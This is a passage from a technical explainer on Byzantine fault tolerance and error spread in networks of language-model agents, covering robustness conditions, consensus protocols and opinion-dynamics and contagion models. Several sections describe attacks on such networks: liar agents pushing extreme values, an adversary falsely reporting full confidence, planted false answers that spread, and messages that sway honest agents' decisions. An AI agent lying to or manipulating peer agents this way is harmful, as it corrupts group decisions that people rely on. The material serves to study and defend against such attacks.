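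| F among any honest agent's neighbours | The same value to all neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust is enough; (F + 1)-robust is necessary |
| f in the whole network | Different values to different neighbours | (2f + 1)-robust is enough; the exact condition is that the honest agents alone form an (f + 1)-robust graph |
| f in the whole network | The same value to all neighbours | (f + 1, f + 1)-robust is both necessary and enough |

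The last row uses a stricter property, (r, s)-robustness. It requires that, for any two separate groups, either every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside that group, or at least s members of the two groups combined have at least r neighbours outside their own. If only one agent had enough outside neighbours, an attacker could take over that agent and block convergence, but with f + 1 such agents, at least one is honest.

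The exact conditions matter most for small groups. LeBlanc and colleagues show that a graph of n agents has a robustness of at most n/2, rounded up. Seven agents can therefore reach at most 4, but the simple test for two liars requires 5. An all-to-all group of seven can still tolerate two liars, because the five honest agents alone form a 3-robust graph.

### The cost of extra links

*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) shows that an r-robust graph needs at least 2r − 1 agents and 3r(r − 1)/2 edges. The smallest (2F + 1)-robust networks are therefore almost all-to-all.

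| F | Robustness required by the simple test | Fewest agents | Fewest edges | Edges if all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 30 | 36 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 63 | 78 |

Larger networks can save many more messages. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an r-robust graph stays r-robust if each new agent links to any r or more existing agents. For F = 1, a designer could start with five agents and nine edges, then add 95 agents with three links each. The resulting 100-agent network has 294 edges and exchanges 588 messages per round, compared with 9,900 in an all-to-all network. For F = 2, the same method takes 970 messages per round. The extra links use more tokens and give honest mistakes more routes to spread.

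Building a robust network is much easier than checking whether an existing one is robust. A direct check must examine every pair of non-overlapping groups of agents, which is 966 pairs for seven agents and about 1.7 billion for 20. Lee and Panagou note that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. A designer who removes links to save tokens could therefore make a network too weak without noticing. Spare links provide some protection, since LeBlanc and colleagues show that robustness falls by at most k if each agent loses up to k incoming links.

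### Choosing F

The agents also have to choose F without knowing how many of their neighbours are Byzantine. If F is too low, false values get through. Suppose D holds 20 and uses F = 1, but two of its four neighbours are Byzantine. It receives 18, 22, 90 and 90, drops 18 and one 90, and moves to (20 + 22 + 90)/3 = 44, far outside the honest range.

If F is too high, agents may discard the honest values they need. The eight-agent network converges with F = 1, even if one agent sends everyone the same false value, but with F = 2 it fails to converge even when every agent is honest.

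Overestimating the number of liars did no harm in a test where every language-model agent heard all the others. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model, to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. A filter removed the six highest and six lowest values before each agent chose its next number, although there were only zero, two or four liars. The honest agents agreed in all ten runs for each number of liars. Without the filter, they agreed in six runs with no liars, three runs with two liars and two runs with four liars.

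In this test, every agent had at least 15 values to choose from. In a sparse network, the same filter could remove all the values from an agent's 12 neighbours, leaving the agent with only its own. The liars were also easy to filter out because they had instructions to push towards the ends of the scale. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that liars who stayed within the range of honest values could evade the filter.

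## Do the classical guarantees hold for language-model agents?

The guarantees described so far are theorems about honest agents that follow a fixed rule. A language model may answer the same question differently the second time, or change its answer because another agent argued well. The theorems still apply if an ordinary program beside each model sends, signs and counts the messages, but not if a developer just tells the models to talk until they agree. Either way, the agreed answer can still be wrong.

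### Different answers and different wording

Castro and Liskov's replicas stay identical only if their commands are deterministic, meaning that a command and the current state together determine the next state and the response (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, *The End of Consensus Research?*, 2026). A question to a language model doesn't meet this condition. If seven replicas each ask their own model whether to pay invoice 118, some may get "pay" and others "hold", even though all seven ran the same command at the same point in the sequence.

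A majority among language-model agents can also shift to a different answer. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2025) describes three agents working on a mathematics problem. Two answer 17 and one answers 13. After they read each other's reasoning, one of the first two switches to 13, giving that answer the majority. By contrast, in Paxos and Raft, two widely used protocols for machines that may crash, a value that a majority has accepted is final.

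Ruan and colleagues' protocol, Aegean, therefore waits until enough agents have given the same answer for a set number of consecutive rounds. It finished 1.2 to 20 times faster than earlier methods, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs. The proof that its answers never get worse relies on the strong assumption that an agent that reads other agents' answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. To support this assumption, Ruan and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on competition problems rose from 70% to 72% after it read a weaker model's answers. Some answers could still have got worse even though the average improved, and many did get worse in the debates that Becker and colleagues studied. Aegean also assumes that agents may stop responding but never lie.

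Wording causes a separate problem, because Byzantine protocols count identical messages. One invoice agent may write "hold, the goods never arrived" and another "don't pay until the warehouse confirms delivery". A program comparing the two texts finds no match. The company can avoid this by making every agent choose "pay" or "hold" and counting only that word.

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to certify the agents' reasons as well as their verdicts. Their protocol converts each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for 2f + 1 agents whose explanations lie close together. In the test, attackers gave the same verdict as the honest agents and corrupted only the reasoning. This check could not separate corrupted explanations from honest ones because the honest ones varied so much. A tenth of the honest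 explanations lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre of their group, while typical attacks lay only 0.58 to 0.85 radians from it. A stricter output format cut the honest spread to about a twentieth of its original size, which made the attacks stand out. Xu and colleagues also proved that, for the same level of guarantee, certifying reasons never lets a group settle more cases than certifying verdicts alone.

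Xu and colleagues found a flaw in their own protocol, unrelated to wording. Eight honest agents split five to three, and two Byzantine agents joined the three, which tied the vote at five each. The published tie-break rule happened to favour the honest minority's verdict, and its five votes were enough for a valid certificate. The researchers now require the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote.

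### Honest agents that change their minds

In the classical theory, a liar can send an honest agent false values but can't change the rule that the agent applies to them. A language model receives its instructions and its neighbours' messages as text in the same context, so a message can affect how the agent decides as well as the information it uses.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of this, in which an agent chose between routes it couldn't observe, using overlapping reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent wasn't warned that any of them might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to about 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for its stronger Mythos 5.

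An agent that believes a liar still follows the protocol, so it counts as honest even though its vote helps the liar. If two Byzantine invoice agents persuade two honest ones to approve a false invoice, "pay" gets four of the seven votes, even though the number of Byzantine agents is within the limit of two.

### Copies that share faults

The limit f is hard to choose when all the agents are built on one model, because they may fail together. When Anthropic had 30 such agents start building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". That did little harm, but if 18 of 30 invoice agents misread a delivery record in the same way, they would outvote the rest.

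In tests based on the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model misread their teammates at the same time far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Some of this excess came from situations that were hard for every model. The rest was specific to the model and was larger in more accurate models. Claude Opus 5.5 showed it clearly, while Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini did not. A team of different models avoids the model-specific part but still makes mistakes in situations that are hard for all of them.

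The shared part of models' errors can be large. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

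Adding voters doesn't remove errors that all the agents share. If seven agents each err independently on 10% of invoices, a majority is wrong on only about 0.3%. But if 5% of invoices come with a smudged delivery record that misleads every agent, the majority is wrong on at least 5%, whether the company runs seven agents or 700. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive such a floor and estimate how errors overlap from 174,384 votes by 28 models. They also found that a simple majority is often the wrong threshold. Setting the number of votes needed for approval according to the loss from each kind of mistake reduced losses by about 13%, even when the calculation treated errors as independent. A company that loses far more from a false payment than from a delay might therefore require five or six approvals out of seven.

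### Reaching agreement by talking

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on a number. Each honest agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on any one of these starting numbers. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

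With no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Ordinary programs would succeed every time in a single round, for example by exchanging their starting numbers and all adopting the smallest. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate also fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

Half of the set-ups used a prompt that mentioned possible Byzantine agents. For Qwen3-14B, this warning alone lowered success from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time to agreement, even though every agent was honest. Adding such a warning may therefore make a group less reliable.

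Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one liar sharply reduced success. Most failures were runs that reached round 50 without agreement, and the groups rarely stopped on an invalid result, so the liars damaged liveness much more than safety. The simulation limited the liars by forcing them to send everyone the same message. With up to three liars, the groups were within the one-third bound, so a classical protocol would have brought the honest agents to a common number, though not necessarily one of their starting numbers.

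The experiment covers two small models from one family and a single strategy for the liars, so its success rates are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. Anthropic has tested stronger models for a different weakness in group discussion. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and the facts showing that the other was better were each known to only one agent. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Even capable agents can agree on the wrong answer because none of them pushes the group to consider the evidence that would change it.

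Anand and Pappas also had 15 honest Llama agents try to agree on a number, and found that discussion often failed to produce agreement even when the number of liars was well within the one-third bound. More rounds didn't reliably help. With two liars, the honest agents agreed in 40% of runs after 10 rounds, 70% after 20 and 20% after 30. With six liars, they never agreed. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

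Their filter for extreme numbers, which is ordinary code, raised agreement to nearly 100% when set to the true number of liars. It even worked with more liars than the bound allows, because these liars used a weak strategy. This is consistent with the theory, which implies only that some strategy can defeat any given protocol once the liars exceed the bound. In a second, densely linked network where not every agent heard every other, the models agreed in most runs without the filter, so it added little.

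### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven language-model agents kept working even when six members were malicious, which seems to break the one-third bound.

Their "malicious" agents were weaker models. In the first experiment, the honest agent ran GPT-4o mini and the other six ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tried to answer correctly. The agents answered ten grade-school mathematics problems, which the researchers picked because strong models tend to solve them and weak ones tend not to. In the all-to-all network, 63% of the agents' answers were right before any discussion. Even if the honest agent made no mistakes, the six "malicious" ones must have been right about 57% of the time.

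Zheng and colleagues then built a method that gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group finally chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. One version asks each model to state its confidence as a number. The other uses a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

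The classifier did much better. In an all-to-all group where only the honest agent started with the right answer, all seven agents ended with it on every question. In a star-shaped network with a weak model at the centre, only two of the seven did, but Zheng and colleagues still counted every round as correct because the final step picked the right answer. Stated confidence was less reliable, and the all-to-all group using it chose correctly on only three of ten questions that test whether models refuse harmless requests.

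These results don't conflict with the one-third bound, which concerns agreement between honest agents when nobody can check the answer independently. With six Byzantine agents out of seven, the one honest agent has no other honest agent to agree with, but it can still be right because it can solve a mathematics problem itself. The same applies to an invoice agent that can read the delivery record. But if the remaining budget covers only one of two equally valid invoices, no calculation can determine which to pay, and the honest agents need a protocol to make the same choice.

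Lee and colleagues object that the method trusts each agent's own report of its confidence, which a real attacker would falsify. They tested it on commonsense questions with four GPT-5 agents, two weaker agents and one adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. In the all-to-all network, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%. A classifier that reads the models' internal activity is harder to fool if one trusted operator runs all the models. If another company runs some of them, that company has to supply the readings and could falsify them.

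### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues' alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents say about their own reliability. It adapts the W-MSR rule from numbers to written answers:

1. **Answer.** Each agent answers the question, then rates its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. **Score.** It receives its neighbours' answers and rates each one itself. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently before comparing.
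3. **Filter.** It looks at the neighbours that scored below its own answer and drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. **Revise.** It reads the remaining answers, sorted by score, and writes a new one. It may keep its old answer if it still considers it correct.

The agents repeat the last three steps for a set number of rounds, six in the experiments. Suppose F = 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent drops the three lowest-scoring answers and revises its own using the other three. W-MSR would also drop extreme values at the top, but here the agent keeps them because a high score is supposed to mean a good answer.

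The network must be (F + 1)-robust. Each agent then keeps at least one neighbour after filtering, and the network doesn't split into isolated groups. This requirement is weaker than the (2F + 1)-robustness that W-MSR uses, but it only keeps information flowing. It doesn't ensure that the agents converge or that they are right.

Lee and colleagues compared the protocol with the confidence-weighted method in groups of seven. The table gives their results for all-to-all networks. The GPT-5.6 Sol test had four strong agents and three adversaries, and the other tests each had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. A majority counts as correct if most of the non-adversarial agents finished with the right answer.

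| Questions and strong model | Strong agents right before discussion | Strong agents right after Self-Anchored Consensus | Correct majorities, Self-Anchored Consensus | Correct majorities, confidence weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini | 81% | 78% | 78% | 49% |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 83% | 82% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 72% | 74.6% | 47.2% |
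| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B Thinking | 74% | 67% | 76.7% | 0% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93% | 93.3% | 10% |

The protocol clearly protects strong agents better than confidence weighting does, but it is less clear whether the discussion was worthwhile. In four of the five tests, the strong agents were slightly less accurate after the discussion. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents had solved every problem before they exchanged a message, so a plain vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by at least four to three. Weak agents gained more from the discussion, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to about 55%.

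The adversaries were also easy to detect. They sent answers that a weak model had given to different questions, so an agent could reject them by solving the problem itself. A plausible solution with one subtle mistake would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may also give correct neighbours low scores and discard them. Shared faults make the scores even less reliable, because an agent that runs the same model as its neighbour may repeat the neighbour's mistake when checking its answer, and give it a high score.

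With seven agents and six rounds, checking every neighbour takes 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls per question, compared with seven calls if the agents answer independently and vote. The experiments covered only groups of seven and nine agents, and only questions with a known right answer.

### Choosing an answer without a leader

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a leaderless system in which worker agents answer a question in parallel without communicating with one another. Separate evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency, and send their scores to all the other evaluators.

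The remaining steps run in ordinary code. A classical protocol called reliable broadcast ensures that all honest evaluators receive the same scores, even if an evaluator tries to send different scores to different recipients. Each evaluator then computes the geometric median of the scores for each answer, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them all. A minority of extreme scores moves this point much less than it would move an average. Because all honest evaluators do the same calculation on the same scores, they select the same answer.

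The design avoids a weakness of leader-based systems, in which the group must start again after each bad leader and may get several in a row. In a simulation of this worst case, the time to agreement grew with the number of Byzantine agents under leader-based protocols but stayed at about 221 seconds under DecentLLMs.

DecentLLMs' advantage in accuracy is less convincing. It scored 71% on 100 exam questions, compared with 64% for voting with a two-thirds quorum and 50% for majority voting. But Jo and Park didn't run either voting system. They assumed that a two-thirds vote would select the answer ranked about a third of the way down the list and that a majority vote would select the one in the middle. The experiment therefore compares the top-ranked answer with lower-ranked ones.

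In the one question the paper describes in detail, the evaluators gave a wrong answer 83.0 points out of 100, a higher score than two of the correct answers received. With eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when up to six Byzantine ones were added. With seven Byzantine evaluators, it chose the Byzantine worker's answer, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. Six out of 14 is more than a third, but this doesn't exceed the classical limits either, because Jo and Park assume signed messages and known time limits. Under these conditions, the classical theory allows almost half the agents to be Byzantine.

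### Do the guarantees apply, and to what?

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* concludes that the classical guarantees are "inapplicable" to networks of language-model agents. It argues that the theory assumes deterministic and verifiable agents, a known number of Byzantine agents, and sudden failures. It also says Jo and Park prove that such networks need ways of verifying messages that no classical protocol provides. Jo and Park's paper contains no such proof, and it relies on a classical broadcast protocol.

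The survey's other arguments are only partly right. A Byzantine agent may do anything, so the classical model already covers random, opaque or slowly worsening behaviour. Honest agents needn't be deterministic, since those in Ben-Or's protocol toss coins. The designer doesn't need to know how many agents are Byzantine, only an upper limit. The survey's stronger argument is that a compromise can spread from agent to agent until the number of Byzantine agents exceeds that limit. Restoring agents periodically, as Castro and Liskov do with their replicas, helps only if the operator can restore agents faster than the compromise spreads.

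Finding a right answer is different from reaching agreement, and Zheng and colleagues confuse the two when they argue that language-model agents exceed the classical bound. Attempts to rebuild the guarantees are more promising, but they add assumptions about the models' judgement. Aegean requires that agents never get worse by reading other agents' output, and Self-Anchored Consensus works well only if the agents' scores reflect correctness. An operator has to test these assumptions for each model and task, and again after every update.

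For many networks, the safest approach is to leave agreement to ordinary code. On each invoice, the process could run as follows:

1. Each of the seven models reads the documents and returns "pay" or "hold" once. If a model doesn't answer in time, its program records "hold".
2. The program signs this verdict together with the invoice number and sends the same message to the other six.
3. The programs run a Byzantine agreement protocol until they all have the same list of seven verdicts.
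4. Each program counts the list by the same rule, and agents A, D and F act on the result.

This removes most of the mismatches. A model might answer differently next time, but the programs record its answer and never repeat the question. Agent G can no longer equivocate by accident, since its model doesn't write to each recipient separately. Nobody can persuade an honest agent to change its answer during the vote, because the models don't see each other's messages. If the agents must agree on a longer text, such as a letter to a supplier, they can vote on a single draft, since every copy is identical.

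The guarantee then depends on keeping the model away from the program. An agent that can run commands on its own machine might change the code or use the signing key, and an attacker who controls the model could make it do so. The code also can't correct a verdict that most of the models get wrong.

Language models can still help write such code. Burgelin and colleagues built a system in which an AI agent designed a new agreement protocol in about 24 hours, for roughly $199 in computing. The protocol was 12% faster on average than the best existing one when half the requests changed data. The agent also produced a computer-checked proof that the protocol as modelled is safe, but the proof doesn't cover liveness. The same system found four previously unknown safety flaws in published protocols, so a company that relies on such code should check that a proof covers the exact version it runs.

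## How do errors and false beliefs spread between agents?

In many networks, agents read one another's messages and revise their answers, so one agent's mistake can become another's. When ordinary code runs the vote, each agent instead commits to a verdict before it sees any others. Researchers use two kinds of model to describe how mistakes spread. Persuasion models treat a belief as a number that messages raise or lower. Contagion models treat a false claim as an infection that an agent either carries or doesn't. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to add links to a network.

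### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of how people's opinions change in 1990. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied it to language-model agents. In each round, an agent's new belief is a weighted average of its original belief, its last belief and its neighbours' last beliefs:

bᵢ(t+1) = γsᵢ + (1 − γ)αbᵢ(t) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) Σ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

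Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief after round t, expressed as a probability, and sᵢ is its prior, the belief it held before any discussion. The stubbornness γ is the weight the agent puts on its prior. The agent puts a share α of the remaining weight on its own previous belief and divides the rest among its neighbours. The trust weight wᵢⱼ is the fraction of the neighbours' portion that goes to neighbour j, so an agent's trust weights add up to 1. Agents can differ in γ and α.

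Suppose the seven invoice agents all hear one another, and each agent's belief is the probability that an invoice should be paid. B has misread the delivery record and never moves from 1. The other six have a prior of 0, give it a weight of γ = 0.2, keep no weight on their last belief (α = 0) and trust their six neighbours equally. These six start alike and follow the same rule, so they always share one belief, x:

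x(t+1) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (1 + 5x(t))/6

Their belief rises to 0.13 in the first round, 0.22 in the second and 0.28 in the third. It settles at 0.4, the solution of x = 0.8(1 + 5x)/6. If the priors carry no weight, the equation becomes x = (1 + 5x)/6, and its only solution is 1. The whole group then converges on B's belief, just as the others converged on a single fixed value under repeated averaging.

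Small differences in stubbornness (γ) can decide the outcome. If each agent pays when its belief is above 0.5, all six hold the invoice at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0.1, their beliefs settle at 0.6 and all six pay. The tipping point is γ = 1/7, or 1/n in a fully connected group of n agents, including the fixed one. Larger groups are therefore safer against a single fixed agent. With 13 agents and γ = 0.2, the others' beliefs settle at 0.25.

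Giving weight to the last belief (α) also protects the agents, as long as the prior has some weight too (γ > 0). With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the six settle at 0.25 instead of 0.4, because their neighbours' influence has halved while the prior's weight is unchanged. With γ = 0, a higher α only delays the takeover.

The drawback of stubbornness is that it makes agents resist a correct colleague as well as a mistaken one. If B were the only agent to have read the delivery record properly, the same equation would keep the other six at 0.4.

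### Where the mistaken agent sits

The layout of the network also affects how errors spread. In a star, the agents at the edge receive messages only from the agent at the centre. The table compares the example above with an experiment by Abedini and colleagues on groups of six, in which one attacker defended a wrong answer. The last column gives the share of honest agents' answers that changed from right to wrong, on questions the group got right without an attacker.

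| Position of the fixed agent | Belief of the others in the seven-agent example | Answers turned wrong in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.80 | 65% |
| Fully connected group | 0.40 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 0.29 at the centre, 0.23 at the edge | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so only their order can be compared, and it is the same in both. A mistaken coordinator does the most damage because the other agents receive information only from it. Adding more agents at the edge doesn't change this. Similarly, in the experiment, enlarging the group from four agents to eight helped less when the attacker was at the centre.

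### How well the equation fits real agents

Abedini and colleagues tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, on questions about common sense and choosing software tools. In each of ten rounds, every agent reported a probability for each possible answer. The researchers afterwards fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen equation, which the agents never saw, to the reported beliefs.

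The equation fitted the data closely, with an R² (the share of the variation in beliefs it accounts for) between 0.85 and 0.98 across models and tasks. When the researchers fitted it only up to round seven and used it to predict rounds eight to ten, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97. The smallest model, Ministral-3-14B, had the lowest scores. These averages combine star and fully connected networks, so they don't show whether the equation fits one layout better than the other.

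The prompts may explain part of the fit. Abedini and colleagues gave agents different personalities. They told the most agreeable agents to shift their belief by 70% to 80% when another agent offered any reasoning, and the least agreeable to keep the same probabilities unless another agent proved them wrong. An agent that follows such instructions already behaves much like a weighted average.

A high R² is also easier to achieve when beliefs change little, because predicting no change is then fairly accurate. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, avoided this problem by predicting the change in belief between consecutive rounds. On this harder test, the Friedkin–Johnsen equation reached an R² of 0.30 to 0.37 on the runs used to fit it and 0.04 to 0.12 on new runs.

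The agents' beliefs also rose higher than the equation allows, since a weighted average can never exceed the highest starting belief. In 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability an agent assigned to the right diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above every starting value. The same happened in 23% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. In one run, the probability rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

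One possible reason is that agents exchange arguments as well as probabilities. If two agents are each 60% sure for different reasons, both can become surer after hearing the other, whereas averaging would leave them at 60%. Pokharel and Dantu instead propose that each agent has a hidden internal belief, different from its first answer, that continues to influence it. Adding this hidden belief to the equation raised R² on new runs to 0.44 for Llama but did not improve it for the other two models. The study was small, with three agents in a ring, ten medical cases and five rounds of revision.

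The equation is therefore more reliable for comparing layouts than for predicting what a particular agent will believe. It also assumes that agents report their beliefs accurately, but *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that every model tested distorted the beliefs it passed on. GPT models exaggerated in both directions, while Llama 4 Scout shifted everything downwards. In groups that gave their priors no weight, one-sided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Groups that stayed anchored to their priors ended much closer to the correct value.

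### The reproduction factor

Averages suit questions of degree, such as how likely an invoice is to be valid, but a specific false claim, such as "the warehouse has confirmed delivery", is easier to model as a contagion. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models how one such claim spreads through a network. In this model, an agent that receives the claim may reject it, or adopt it and pass it on as true. An agent that has adopted the claim may later correct itself, but it can become vulnerable again if it loses the evidence behind the correction.

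The reproduction factor R is the average number of new agents that each carrier leads to adopt the claim early in the spread. If R = 0.5, 100 carriers lead to 50 more, then 25, then about 12, and the total, including the original 100, approaches 200. Whenever R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the spread dies out. If R = 1.5, 100 carriers lead to 150 more, then 225, and the generations keep growing until few agents are left that haven't met the claim.

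If every agent has k neighbours, the factor is

R = qτk

Here τ is the average number of times a carrier exposes each neighbour to the claim before it corrects itself, and q is the chance that a neighbour adopts the claim after an exposure. With q = 1/3, τ = 0.12 and k = 16, R is 0.64. Agents can lower q by checking claims before repeating them. They can also lower τ by correcting themselves sooner, and halving the time a carrier takes to do so halves R.

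When agents have different numbers of neighbours, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix replaces k. This eigenvalue is never below the average number of neighbours and can be much higher. A star of 32 agents averages just under two neighbours per agent, but its eigenvalue is √31, or about 5.6, because the central agent can pass a claim to all the others. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines a similar factor for hallucinated claims, with a separate value for each agent's effect on each other agent.

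An average can hide how unevenly agents spread a claim. In the simulated attacks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents that caught the infection early enough to pass it on did not infect any others, while the top 20% caused 62% of the spread.

### Accuracy against spread

Links also let agents correct one another. Niu and colleagues model this benefit as a single vote, in which each agent adopts the majority answer among its own and its neighbours'. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, independently of one another, and the target is 90% accuracy after the vote. Fifteen votes give about 89% accuracy and 17 give just over 90%, so each agent needs at least 16 neighbours.

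Errors spread through the same links, so k must also be low enough to keep R below 1. The table applies both conditions with τ = 0.12.

| Chance of adoption, q | R with 16 neighbours | Neighbours per agent that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 1/2 | 0.96 | 16 only |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | none |

The operator can link all the agents if they are hard to fool, but if they adopt two thirds of the false claims they encounter, no network satisfies both conditions. The operator must then improve the agents or accept a lower target. These inputs are illustrative, not measured from real agents. The calculation also overestimates accuracy for copies of one model, because copies share mistakes. Their 17 votes are less informative than 17 independent votes, so the minimum number of neighbours may be higher or may not exist.

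Niu and colleagues also simulated 21,000 outbreaks in groups of 32, counting an outbreak as large if at least seven agents adopted the claim. With q = 1/3, large outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at 16 neighbours and 19.6% at 30, as R rose from 0.64 to 1.20. With q = 2/3, the share rose from 26.6% to 58.4%. In a group this small, chance lets some claims spread widely when R is below the threshold of 1 and causes many to die out when R is above it.

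### When each sender has a fixed budget

The formula R = qτk assumes that each new link brings extra messages, as it does when the invoice agents send every verdict to all their neighbours. Other agents consult only a few colleagues per task, however many they could contact. Suppose a carrier sends M messages in total before correcting itself and divides them evenly among its k neighbours. Each neighbour then receives M/k messages on average, so

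R = q × (M/k) × k = qM

The number of neighbours cancels out of R because each new link gives the claim another route but reduces the traffic on every existing one. With M = 1.8 and q = 2/3, R is 1.2 whether an agent has eight neighbours or 30.

The spread can still depend on the layout, because R describes only how it begins. In the simulations with this budget and q = 2/3, large outbreaks occurred in 15.8% to 28.2% of runs, depending on the number of neighbours. The accuracy benefit may also change, because the accuracy calculation assumes that every vote arrives, and a sender with few messages can't give all its neighbours a vote. To compare layouts, an operator therefore needs to know how many messages agents send in each one, as well as how many links they have.

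### Why extra links can weaken a persuader

In the contagion model without a budget, extra links always help a false claim spread, because every contact with a carrier is another chance to adopt it and contact with non-believers has no effect. Extra links can dilute the claim in the persuasion model, where agents average beliefs and each non-believer therefore pulls its neighbours' beliefs back down.

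*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) gives some support to dilution. Its 4,400 simulated discussions covered 55 policy statements, four GPT and Gemini models and five networks of 18 to 42 agents. When a single agent argued for a statement, 69% to 83% of the others moved noticeably towards it in the four sparser networks, depending on the model, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network.

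Adding an opponent reversed the pattern. Between 49% and 68% of agents then moved towards the first persuader in the densest network, compared with 37% to 55% in the others. Only one of the five networks was dense, and the agents' starting beliefs depended on their positions, so something other than density may have caused the difference. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a sparse network is always safer. Cutting links may limit the spread of a false claim that agents adopt as soon as they see it, but it can also cut agents off from others who would have argued against the claim.

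### A controlled test with grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues tested how extra links affected six copies of xAI's model grok-4.3. They wrote 36 fictional problems, each with two possible answers, and planted a false answer in one agent. The other agents each had a private source that supported the right answer. The prompt stated a reliability of 0.80 for a colleague's false report and between 0.74 and 0.90 for the private sources.

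| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that adopted the false answer | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it | Share of the other five agents eventually misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1/3 | 33% |

The first two results are averages over all 36 problems, and the last covers 12 problems on which the researchers let the spread continue until it stopped. More neighbours meant more adoptions in total, but each exposed agent was no more likely to adopt.

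The constant one-third adoption rate comes from the experiment's design. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the more reliable source. Two of the six private sources, at 0.74 and 0.78, were less reliable than the colleague's report, so the agents holding them adopted the colleague's answer. The agent with a source at 0.80 answered that it was unsure, and the other three kept the right answer. The experiment confirms that exposing more agents produces more adoptions when q stays the same. It doesn't show how readily grok-4.3 adopts a colleague's claim when the sources have no reliability labels.

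The design also explains why the spread stopped growing, even though the first carrier's average of 1.33 or 1.67 adoptions resembles the start of an epidemic. Each agent had four or five neighbours, so the false answer reached every agent that could give way. Apart from the agent with the planted answer, there were never more than two such agents, so none were left to convince.

### Hallucinations along a chain

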